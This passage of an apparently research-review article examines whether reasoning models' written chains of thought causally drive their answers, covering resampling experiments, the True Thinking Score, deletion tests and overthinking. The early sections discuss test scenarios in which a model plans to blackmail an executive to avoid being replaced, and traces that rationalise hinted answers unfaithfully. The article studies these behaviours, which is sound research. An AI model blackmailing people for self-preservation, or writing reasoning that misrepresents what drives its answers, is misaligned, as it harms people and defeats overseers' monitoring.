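The low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for plans to blackmail Johnson. The high score is unsurprising because the measure keeps such plans out of the trace completely, and a trace that never mentions one is unlikely to end in blackmail. The low score was not guaranteed, since a model might well have dropped the threat once it stopped writing about its own survival. Inserting self-preservation statements also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, whether the researchers brought the sentences in from outside or had the model produce them.

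Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements rationalize the decision after the fact. But they call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether current models act to preserve themselves. A self-preservation goal could operate inside a model without appearing in its trace, in which case removing sentences would not remove it. The result also comes from a single scenario.

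### Sentences that the model could have written itself

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the replacement text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Earlier experiments often used handwritten sentences, which are usually off-policy.

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as doubts, ethical considerations or suggestions of another approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

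Most off-policy insertions barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The same pattern appeared when the researchers inserted the sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones.

They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. They did the same for mathematics problems. The table gives the share of insertions with no visible local effect:

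| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored foreign sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But this explains only part of the difference in outcomes. Handwritten sentences changed the plan locally almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% vs. 67.4% of cases), yet they barely affected the final decision. In many traces, the model must have changed course briefly, then returned to its earlier plan. An experimenter who looked only at the final decision would wrongly conclude that the handwritten doubts did not influence the reasoning.

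In a presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy edits to error correction, in which the model treats a sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". The results of Napa and colleagues fit "not relevant" better. A resampled doubt is also more likely to address what the model has just written. For example, after speculating that Johnson's lover might have his passcode, the model wrote that the idea was speculative and turned to another plan. A general remark such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" gives the model less to respond to, so some of the advantage of on-policy edits may come from their more specific content.

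Off-policy edits don't always have weaker effects. In the mathematics results, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

### Can the experiment change the mechanism?

*Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), a paper from Brown University, raises a more basic objection, that an edit may change the mechanism it is meant to reveal. Kang, Musker and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the altered text, or with the original 541. Across 256 problems, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time.

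To test whether the model uses its written work, the researchers recorded how it distributes its attention over unaltered traces of other problems, and forced it to use the same attention patterns on the altered traces. It then followed the altered number in 73.3% of cases. With patterns recorded from other altered traces, it did so in 14.7%, so imposing a recorded pattern does not by itself explain the increase. When the model is free to adjust its attention, it seems to rely less on a number that conflicts with the rest of the trace. An unaltered trace has no such conflict, so the model may rely on the number much more there.

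The trace also contains 511 twice, so Kang and colleagues could test redundancy by changing either copy or both. The model followed the altered number in 9.4% of cases when they changed only the first copy, 21.1% when they changed only the second, and 100% when they changed both. As in the trace about the hall, changing a single copy greatly understates how much the model depends on the number.

Some written steps may not contribute to the answer in the way they appear to. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an error, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled continuations. In 13.3%, it carried the error through the calculation but then stated the correct answer, which suggests that it had obtained the answer another way. In a further 10%, it added an unnecessary step that brought the calculation back to the correct result. They conclude that the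 traces mix real intermediate computation with justification, and that the proportions depend partly on the test.

Their evidence is limited to simple addition, and the attention effect was weaker in most of the other steps that showed it. They also built the traces from a template that imitated the model's usual style, so even the "unaltered" traces were not quite the model's own. Still, the gap between 21.1% and 73.3% is large enough to cast doubt on any conclusion that a step is idle just because the model overruled an error in it.

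On-policy resampling partly answers this objection. If the replacement is a sentence the model could have written there, the model could have produced the edited text on its own. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so any doubt or correction that follows is part of its normal behavior. The altered sums in the addition experiment, by contrast, are errors the model would rarely make.

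But resampling cannot show how a model would respond to text that it never writes, such as a wrong result for 511 + 30. Measuring resilience can also produce unnatural traces as the rounds accumulate. Each new sentence may be plausible in context, but after an obvious idea has been removed ten times, the remaining trace may be one the model would almost never produce. This affects the most resilient ideas, which the stricter measure was designed for. On-policy resampling is therefore better for showing how the model's choices affect the outcome than how it computes an answer from a given text.

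### Influence without a decisive sentence

The experiment with the professor's hint also shows how influence builds up within a trace. Macar and colleagues moved the openings of 40 traces to a prompt without the hint, cutting each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. The hint could therefore affect the answer only through the transplanted sentences.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post about the experiment, illustrates this with a 30-sentence trace. The model might choose the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% of the time with the first eight sentences transplanted, so those sentences add 20 percentage points. In the actual traces, the rate usually rose gradually rather than at a single sentence.

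The rise itself was expected, since the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a nearly complete trace makes its conclusion easy to predict. The gradual shape is more informative. If the hint worked by inserting one decisive false claim, the rate should have jumped at that claim. If the hint made the reasoning obviously illogical, the model without the hint should often have backtracked. Macar and colleagues describe the process as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it reconsiders.

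The word "Wait", a sign of revision, also appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. The hint may work mainly by making the model less likely to correct weak arguments for the hinted answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports evidence that hints affect error correction, but no evidence that this accounts for the hint's whole effect.

An independent blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, repeated the experiment with two smaller models. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for a trace.) It found that the 47 entries in the original data contained only 38 different questions. Transplanting the complete traces still raised the rate of the hinted answer from 29% to 93% in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B, which belongs to a different model family.

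Traces that led to the correct answer had a similar effect, raising the rate of correct answers from 33% to 91% in the distilled model and from 36% to 84% in Qwen3-1.7B. These models seem to adopt the answer a transplanted trace leads to, unless it conflicts with one they already favor. The experiment therefore shows that written reasoning can carry a hint's influence, but we can learn little from the size of the effect about what distinguishes biased reasoning from other reasoning.

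Macar and colleagues found a similar spread of influence when Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. They changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a different ethnicity and gender, and grouped similar sentences from 500 traces for each version of a resume. Few groups had much effect. Among the strongest, remarks that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points, and a remark that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Yet on average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision. This figure comes from a regression, not from edits to the traces, so it is weaker causal evidence than the resampling results.

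This kind of influence is easy to miss with KL scores, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability. Suppose 20 sentences each raise the probability of an answer by three percentage points, taking it from 20% to 80%. Each sentence would score only about 0.002 to 0.003 nats, and the 20 scores would add up to about 0.04, but the divergence between the start and the end would be 0.83 nats. Scoring each sentence separately would therefore reveal no thought anchor, even though the sentences together made an unlikely answer the most likely one.

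## How many steps can be altered or removed without changing the answer?

When many sentences share an influence on the answer, each can seem to have little effect when tested alone. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions. The figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who call such steps "decorative". They tested the steps one at a time, with forced answers, so the figure may include steps that share an influence with others.

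### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues combine a step's necessity, which they measure with the earlier steps intact, and its sufficiency, which they measure after altering the numbers in those steps. The True Thinking Score (TTS) is half the sum of the two absolute values:

TTS(s) = ½ · ( |necessity of s| + |sufficiency of s| )

Sentence 6 in the trace about the hall derives 2,491 by another route. If altering it changes the probability of the answer by 0.02 when sentence 4 is intact, and by 0.60 when sentence 4 contains a wrong product, its score is (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31. Measuring necessity alone would give 0.02, and the sentence would seem to have almost no effect. Because the formula uses absolute values, a misleading step scores as high as a helpful one with effects of the same size.

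To alter a step, the researchers shift each number in it up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If a sentence contains no numbers, they delete it. They then append "The final result is" and measure the probability of the answer the model gave after its full trace.

Because the score averages necessity and sufficiency, many steps can't score high. A step that duplicates an earlier result has a necessity near 0 and a sufficiency of at most 1, so it can't score much above 0.5. The same limit applies to a step that works only in combination with earlier ones, because its sufficiency is near 0. To score above 0.7, a step needs both effects to be larger than 0.4, which means it has to affect the answer when everything before it is right and still lead to the answer when the numbers before it are wrong. A sentence that states the final result for the first time can do both, but most steps in a chain of calculations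 can't.

### Scores from 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters

On AIME problems, the steps of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues present the 2.3% as evidence that a small subset of steps drives the model's answer. Given the ceiling, that figure leaves out any step that is only necessary or only sufficient, so it is a poor estimate of how many steps the model uses.

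The May 2026 version of the paper adds larger and newer models, up to the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and reports the share of steps that scored 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, that share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures are better evidence of low influence, because a score that low means that neither effect exceeded one percentage point. The share differs by a factor of two between models, so no single percentage describes reasoning models in general.

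Some checks, restatements, variable definitions, alternative routes and even calculations scored low. In one example, a model must find the side of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It derives 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 and rounds to 4.14. Then it writes "wait", repeats the calculation with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the recheck scored below 0.005. About 12% of self-verification steps scored that low in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 21% in the smaller Nemotron-1.5B.

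The recheck was unnecessary because 4.14 had already appeared. Its low sufficiency is more informative, because a working backup should have helped once the earlier numbers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues add that altering the steps before such rechecks could always turn a right answer into a wrong one, even though the recheck might contain enough information to restore the right answer. This is partly because they selected rechecks with low scores. The result also shows only that the model's answer followed the altered steps when they conflicted with the recheck. The addition experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that a model may treat a number differently when an edit makes the surrounding text inconsistent.

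### Low scores that the test can produce by itself

Later steps scored higher on average, as one would expect when the model is forced to answer partway through its trace. If it has a 1% chance of giving its eventual answer at that point, with or without the latest step, that step's effect can't be larger than 0.01. The score can therefore miss plans, such as the decision to work out the decimal value of 66666.

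Long traces also push scores down arithmetically. When the researchers delete a sentence, its necessity is the difference between two successive forced answers:

necessity of s = P(answer | earlier steps, s) − P(answer | earlier steps)

If no sentence in a trace contains numbers, the sentences' necessity values add up to the total change in the answer's probability from start to finish, which can't exceed 1. Suppose 144 such sentences each raise the probability by the same amount and together take it from 0 to 1. Each has a necessity of about 0.007. If none is sufficient alone, each scores about 0.0035, which is below the cut-off of 0.005, although together they account for the whole increase. The rule doesn't apply to sentences with numbers, because the researchers alter them instead of deleting them.

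The numerical shifts have their own weakness, because many conclusions don't depend on the last digit. In the trace about 66666, for example, the number would still need 19 bits if we changed its decimal value from 419,430 to 419,433. The sentence that states the value would therefore score near zero, even though a value of 800,000 would have changed the answer. Some of the "causally inert" calculations that Zhao and colleagues describe may be of this kind.

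Sentences without numbers cause a different problem in the sufficiency test. Zhao and colleagues delete such a sentence when it is the step under test, but they change only numbers in the earlier text. Suppose a trace states that a triangle is right-angled and later proves it in words. The "corrupted" context still contains the original statement, so deleting the proof may change nothing in either condition, and the test may miss the redundancy it was meant to expose.

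The paper partly addresses this with CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-5 rewrote each step to make it subtly wrong, for example by changing a statement that bookstores sell both books and periodicals into one about train stations. Most steps still had low scores, so shifting digits can't be the whole explanation. But the answers were still forced, and according to the paper, its method is approximate and may not capture every causal pathway.

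### Removing many steps at once

Scores for single steps don't show whether the low-scoring steps can all be removed together. Pruning tests this more directly, and removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely hurt performance, as Quanta Magazine also reports. This is the paper's best evidence that much of a finished trace isn't needed to produce the answer, because it rules out the possibility that the removed steps were individually dispensable only because they could replace one another. However, a trace with several copies of each result might still produce the answer without any given half of its steps, so the experiment supports the score only to the extent that removing the highest-scoring half hurts performance more.

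Pruning also can't show that the model could have reached the same point without writing the removed steps. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue, about earlier work on shortening traces, that getting the same answer from a shorter trace doesn't mean the removed steps made no causal contribution.

Such findings can be used to shorten traces through self-training, in which a model learns from text it has produced itself. The paper claims a 66% reduction in length, but its own table shows the average trace on MATH falling from 732 to 488 tokens, a smaller but still useful reduction of one third. Since 488 is about two thirds of 732, the 66% figure seems to be the share of tokens that remained after training.

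### Making a model use or ignore a step

The claim that a model doesn't internally use a low-scoring step is about more than the model's behavior, so Zhao and colleagues tried to support it by intervening on activations. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation of steps that scored 0 from the average activation of steps that scored at least 0.9, and called the result the "TrueThinking direction". Adding this direction to a step's activations should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should make the model rely on it less.

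They tested adding the steering direction in cases where the model had ignored a step with altered numbers and still answered correctly. If steering made the model use the altered step, its answer should become wrong. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the answer became wrong in 50% to 56% of cases across three sets of mathematics problems, compared with at most 4% for a random direction of the same size. They tested subtracting the direction in cases where an altered step had misled the model. This restored the right answer in 54% to 69% of cases, compared with 21% to 30% for a random direction. All these rates are for the layer where steering worked best.

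The results were less clear for the other models. In a distilled Llama model, adding the direction spoiled 17.6% of answers on one problem set, while increasing the attention to the step spoiled 24.8%. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME, subtracting the direction restored 91.2% of answers, but a random direction restored 76.5%, so most of the effect didn't depend on the choice of direction.

The test counts any change from right to wrong, even if the altered step does not imply the new answer, so some of the changes may reflect general disruption. An experiment with self-verification avoids this problem. Among cases where the model had followed earlier errors despite a correct recheck, adding the direction to the recheck restored the right answer in up to about 51%, which disruption alone would seldom achieve. Steering also increased attention to the step by an average of 193%.

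The model can evidently give more or less weight to a passage, and researchers can shift that weight. It is less certain that the direction represents "thinking". A step scores 0.9 only if it is almost fully necessary and almost fully sufficient, and many such steps probably state the answer. The direction may therefore partly encode that a sentence contains the result. Adding it to another sentence would then make the model treat the number there as its answer, without reasoning further.

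The steering results support measuring sufficiency. When Zhao and colleagues selected steps by necessity alone, the resulting direction changed 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in the two tests on MATH. When they used the full score, the rates were 38.0% and 62.5%.

### A replication that scores the correct answer

A tutorial for Tinker, a service for training and running open models, repeats the measurement on newer models. Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)* covers 50 MATH problems for each of three models:

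| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per problem | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| Average score | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
| Steps at or below 0.005 | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
| Steps at or above 0.7 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Problems solved | 58% | 60% | 70% |

These shares resemble the original ones, and the tutorial presents them as a validation. However, it tracks the probability of the correct answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues track the probability of the answer the model gave, right or wrong. The tutorial doesn't list this difference among its departures from the paper. In a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the correct one may be improbable throughout, so even the step that caused the mistake can score zero. Thinking Machines did find scores near zero throughout most incorrect traces, and interpreted this as the model never settling on a viable solution.

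The effect could be large. Qwen3.5-4B failed on 42% of the problems. If all traces had the same number of steps, and every step in the failed traces scored near zero, the failed traces would account for 42 of the 59.3 percentage points, and only about 30% of the steps in the correctly solved problems would be low-scoring. The success rates are low for models of this kind, possibly because the tutorial's default settings limit a trace to 4,096 tokens.

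The tutorial also shows that the share of idle steps can rise when the same trace is split into steps differently. Between 36% and 57% of its self-verification steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with 12% to 21% in the original study. Thinking Machines attribute the gap to their method of splitting traces at words like "so" and "wait", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that follows. The announcement contains no new result, so it scores low even if the check itself matters.

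### Deleting sentences from written explanations

A cheaper test costs one or two dollars per model and task and needs no access to a model's probabilities. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *The illusion of reasoning*, asked models to solve problems step by step, then split each response into sentences. They removed one sentence, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity". "Sufficiency" is how often the model reached its original answer when given only a single sentence.

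The study first covered 13 models and now covers 16, with six kinds of task and usually 376 to 500 examples of each. The table shows some of the results for judging whether film reviews are positive and for school mathematics:

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
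| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | 5.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models produce decorative reasoning, but for most of the models, the sentences they tested were probably not the models' own reasoning traces. Their prompt for film reviews asks the model to think through several steps and then conclude, which invites an explanation. The responses were also much shorter than the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, which averaged 144 sentences on much harder problems. On mathematics problems, Claude Opus wrote 2.8 sentences on average, GPT-5.4 wrote 3.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 7.0. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. If a model has already reasoned in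 a hidden trace, its answer depends little on the explanation it then writes.

The paper's opening example, an 11-step medical diagnosis whose last step ends with "Answer: B", points to another difficulty. If a sentence like that stays in the text, the model can copy the answer no matter which earlier sentence the researchers remove.

High necessity scores also need caution. Basu and Chakraborty accept the last number a model writes as its answer to a mathematics problem, so an unfinished or badly formatted reply can count as a changed answer. When they corrected the program that extracts topic labels, Claude's necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%, which shows how sensitive such tests can be. The 91% necessity for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would mean that almost any sentence in a solution is indispensable. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments of von Recum and colleagues, in which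 most reasoning models recovered from far more disruptive edits when they could continue writing.

The comparison with direct answers raises similar doubts. When Basu and Chakraborty asked for a verdict on a film review without any reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 was right 3% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 at most about 1%. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time, so scores this close to zero suggest that the models mostly failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. Basu and Chakraborty, who tried three formats, concluded instead that these models can't answer without writing out steps.

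### Can redundancy explain the low numbers?

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that if a model has several routes to an answer, its steps would look decorative even if it reasoned along all of them. But they argue that if a model has k independent routes, removing one step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity can't exceed 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, would need at least 1,000 routes to a simple verdict, which is implausible.

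Low necessity doesn't imply many routes. If necessity is at most 1/k when there are k routes, then k is at most 1 divided by the necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore allows up to 1,000 routes but doesn't require more than a few. Two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as in the trace about the hall.

Redundancy predicts high sufficiency, although the earlier version of the paper also argued that high sufficiency counts against redundancy. If every sentence alone leads to the answer, removing one leaves plenty of others that do. Sufficiency may also be high because the prompt still contains the question. For example, a model that reads "very, very slow" in the review doesn't need a sentence explaining that slowness is a flaw.

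One of their experiments suggests that models depend much more on single sentences when the task makes those sentences more likely to contain different information. They wrote artificial reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B, removing a sentence changed the answer in 3% to 18% of cases with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues.

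Basu and Chakraborty's results also include cases where steps that seem unnecessary individually are needed together. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 55 percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics when it had to answer without written reasoning, but deleting one sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. They call this pattern "scaffolding" and interpret it to mean that the structure of the reasoning helps but the content of particular steps is arbitrary. The numbers would fit equally well if the model stated each intermediate result more than once. Deleting every statement of a particular result would distinguish the two explanations.

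Nikankin and colleagues come closer to such a test because they ask whether a whole set of steps is sufficient. They count a set as sufficient if at least four of five sampled completions succeed (a threshold of 0.8). They also test every step alone, because a step that gives away the answer would make any set containing it look sufficient. A similar check in the deletion study would have identified sentences like "Answer: B".

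### What "decorative" adds to "low-influence"

In a summary of their paper, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe decorative steps as ones that look like reasoning but that the model doesn't use. They conclude that models often write out reasoning that they don't perform internally. They also suggest that a model might state that it will follow a safety rule while disregarding that statement, but leave this for future work.

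A low score shows only that a particular alteration, followed by a forced answer, barely changed the probability of one outcome. A decorative step would give that result, but so would a plan the model has not yet carried out, a calculation that a small shift doesn't affect, or one of many steps with small effects. Weiyan Shi, one of the paper's four authors, put the practical lesson more cautiously, telling Quanta Magazine that the steps "may not be linked to the final output".

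A more radical view is that even a trace that improves the answer may not do so through its meaning. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, compares traces to words people mumble to jog their memory. His laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when incorrect or irrelevant traces replaced the correct ones, and researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. If he is right, deleting a sentence may change little because its content never mattered, even though the model needs the text as a whole. But this can't be true of every trace, since when Kang and colleagues altered both copies of a sum, the model followed the altered number every time.

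The strong sense of "decorative" best describes steps that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. Finding that point requires measuring how early the answer becomes available, either by forcing the model to answer at different points in the trace or by reading the answer from its activations. Editing one sentence at a time can't show when the model settled.

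## How much is written after the answer has been reached?

A reasoning model overthinks when it continues its trace after more text has stopped improving the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024), an early study of models that reason like OpenAI's o1, found redundant reasoning after a solution had appeared, particularly on simple problems.

The usual test now is to force the model to answer after every step and find the first answer that matches its final one. All later text counts as surplus, even if the final answer is wrong. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five models and five sets of mathematics and science questions. They found that 41% to 52% of the tokens were surplus, depending on the model.

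### First match or lasting match

Suppose a trace has five steps of equal length, the forced answers after them are B, A, B, A and A, and the final answer is A. The forced answer first matches the final answer after step 2, so counting from there makes 60% of the trace surplus. But that surplus includes step 3, which changed the forced answer to B, and step 4, which changed it back to A. The forced answer stays at A from step 4 onward, so counting from the end of step 4 makes only 20% of the trace surplus.

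Min and colleagues count from the first time the forced answer matches the final one. The forced answer can't settle before that first match, so their 41% to 52% is an upper limit on the share of text written after it settled. The true share could be much lower if forced answers fluctuate, especially on multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among four options after every step would have a 76% chance of matching its final answer at least once in the first five steps.

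Another approach is to find the first answer the model writes in its trace without being forced to. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded this point for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in *The First Impression Problem*. Going by their averages, 22% of the model's output came after that first answer on logic puzzles, and 77% on a letter-counting task with Chinese prompts. The share varies so much by task, even for a single model, that a figure for surplus text means little unless the task is given.

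### Step-wise Truncation Probing

One forced answer per cut is a single random draw. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, therefore sample 16 answers at each cut, a method they call Step-wise Truncation Probing. They divide a trace into n steps of roughly 256 tokens. For each k from 0 (no trace at all) to n (the complete trace), they keep the first k steps and calculate P(k), the share of the 16 answers that are correct. They then find the shortest opening with the highest accuracy:

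k* = min{ k : P(k) = max P(j) over all j from 0 to n }

With L(k) as the number of tokens in the first k steps, their two measures are

surplus length = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

lost accuracy = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose a trace has four steps of equal length, and the numbers of correct answers out of 16 at positions 0 to 4 are 4, 8, 15, 15 and 13. The highest accuracy first occurs at position 2, so the surplus length is 50%. The lost accuracy is 15/16 − 13/16, or 12.5 percentage points.

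Guan and colleagues applied this to six models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 traces per model and question. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after k*, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 points lower than at k*.

| Model | Surplus length | Lost accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4% | 5.6 |
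| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.8% | 9.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.6% | 8.9 |

MATH had the most surplus text (78.8%) but lost the least accuracy (1.8 points), while GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, had less surplus text (61.4%) and lost the most accuracy (17.0 points). Most late steps did not change the measured accuracy.

### Choosing the stopping point in hindsight

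These figures overstate the benefit of early stopping, because k* is the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 31 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, each measurement has a standard error of 12.5 points, and the highest of the 31 will typically be about 75%. The formula would then give a loss of about 25 points, although the true loss is zero.

Guan and colleagues show this bias by using only four of their 16 answers per cut, which raises the average surplus from 64.3% to 74.7% and the average loss from 9.0 to 11.1 points. They don't claim that 16 answers are enough to find the true optimum. Drawing new answers at k* after choosing it would remove much of the bias in the measured loss.

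The definition of surplus length also includes the whole trace when a model never answers a question correctly, because its highest accuracy is then zero, which it first reaches at position 0. The whole trace is also surplus when the model always answers correctly without one. An average over all questions therefore combines easy problems that needed no reasoning with hard ones where the reasoning failed.

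The models could also do some of the removed reasoning in their answers. The prompt for mathematics problems asked for step-by-step reasoning, and an answer could run to 4,096 tokens, none of which count towards L. At position 0, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 20% of the AIME problems right. When Dang and colleagues made the same model give only a final answer to the 2024 problems, its most common answer to each problem was wrong. The problem sets only partly overlap, but the gap suggests that many of the answers in the first experiment contained a short solution.

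Guan and colleagues use the same measurements to calculate what an ideal stopping rule could achieve. With access to the answer key, a rule that stopped each trace at its best point could raise accuracy from 72.3% to about 81%, or match the 72.3% with only 14.2% of the usual token budget. A rule that used the answer key to set one token limit per question would reach only about 76%, so much of the apparent gain comes from differences between traces for the same question. Three published stopping methods, which Guan and colleagues adapted for the comparison, all fell short of the corresponding ideal.

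### When further text does harm

A model can also reach the right answer and then give a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. They call it verbose overthinking when the extra text leaves a correct answer unchanged. To force early answers, they cut each trace at every line break and append a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer. Their harm rate is the share of all questions for which at least one forced answer is right but the final answer is wrong.

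Caldarella and colleagues mainly studied models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text alone. Qwen3 had a harm rate of 22.1% on GPQA and 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. Its accuracy with complete traces was 55.8% on GPQA and 58.3% on the AIME. Stopping at the first correct forced answer would have raised this to 77.9% and 91.7%. They conclude that models are limited by their inability to stop at the right time as well as by their ability to reason.

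The gain in accuracy is not separate evidence, though, because it equals the harm rate by definition. Stopping at the first correct answer corrects exactly the questions that the harm rate counts. The model also counts as having reached the right answer if it guesses correctly just once. Ten independent random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 94% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces had 125 cuts on average. Forced answers are far from independent, but some of the harm must come from lucky guesses.

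Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter more when there are only a few options, but they found the opposite. Of the questions that the image models got right at some point, they later lost the right answer on 24% of those that required a written answer and 11% of those that were multiple choice. This is a good argument against luck as the whole explanation, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. The AIME result also suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation, since an AIME answer is a whole number up to 999 and hard to reach by chance, but the competition has only 30 problems a year.

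To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another language model compare the last correct opening with the complete trace in 4,842 harmful cases. Errors of logic and misreadings of the image were the most common causes, and arithmetic errors were not the main cause for any combination of model and benchmark. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring despite explaining that herring would increase.

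### A conflict with an early guess

Dang and colleagues suggest that models keep checking answers that are already right because they form a quick guess when they read the question and check more if their reasoning reaches a different answer. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry", its guess is 2 but its reasoning gives 3, and it then goes over the word again.

To estimate the guess, they made the model skip its trace and answer immediately, 64 times per question with varied prompts. They measured how far these guesses were from the answer the model gave after reasoning, then split the questions in half by that distance. Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger distance, across three models and on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems. For example, DeepSeek-R1's traces for the 2024 AIME averaged 9,764 tokens in that half and 7,935 in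 the other.

Difficulty could explain this, because hard questions probably lead to both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues compared how much the models wrote before their first answer on questions with good and bad guesses, and found little difference. That weakens the explanation, but the amount written is a rough measure of difficulty, because a short solution can still be easy to get wrong.

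They therefore ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written its first answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 54%. Accuracy barely changed on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, going from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 AIME, a difference of three problems. Deleting the question may keep the model from returning to its guess, as they argue, but it also removes the text the model would check its answer against. Either effect could explain the shorter traces.

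In the other experiment, they gave the model the guess beforehand by fine-tuning it on statements about how often a letter occurs in particular words. They then asked it about those words. They fine-tuned the control models on the same kind of statements about other words.

| Planted statements | Length, control | Length, planted | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 355.5 tokens | 454.9 tokens | 89.5% | 83.4% |
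| Right | 600.8 tokens | 412.1 tokens | 67.0% | 76.6% |

This is the most direct evidence for the proposal because the researchers changed what the model had learned about a word without changing the question. However, they tested one distilled model on a very simple task. Accuracy also changed, so the wrong statements caused some mistakes, and some of the additional text may come from confusion rather than needless checking.

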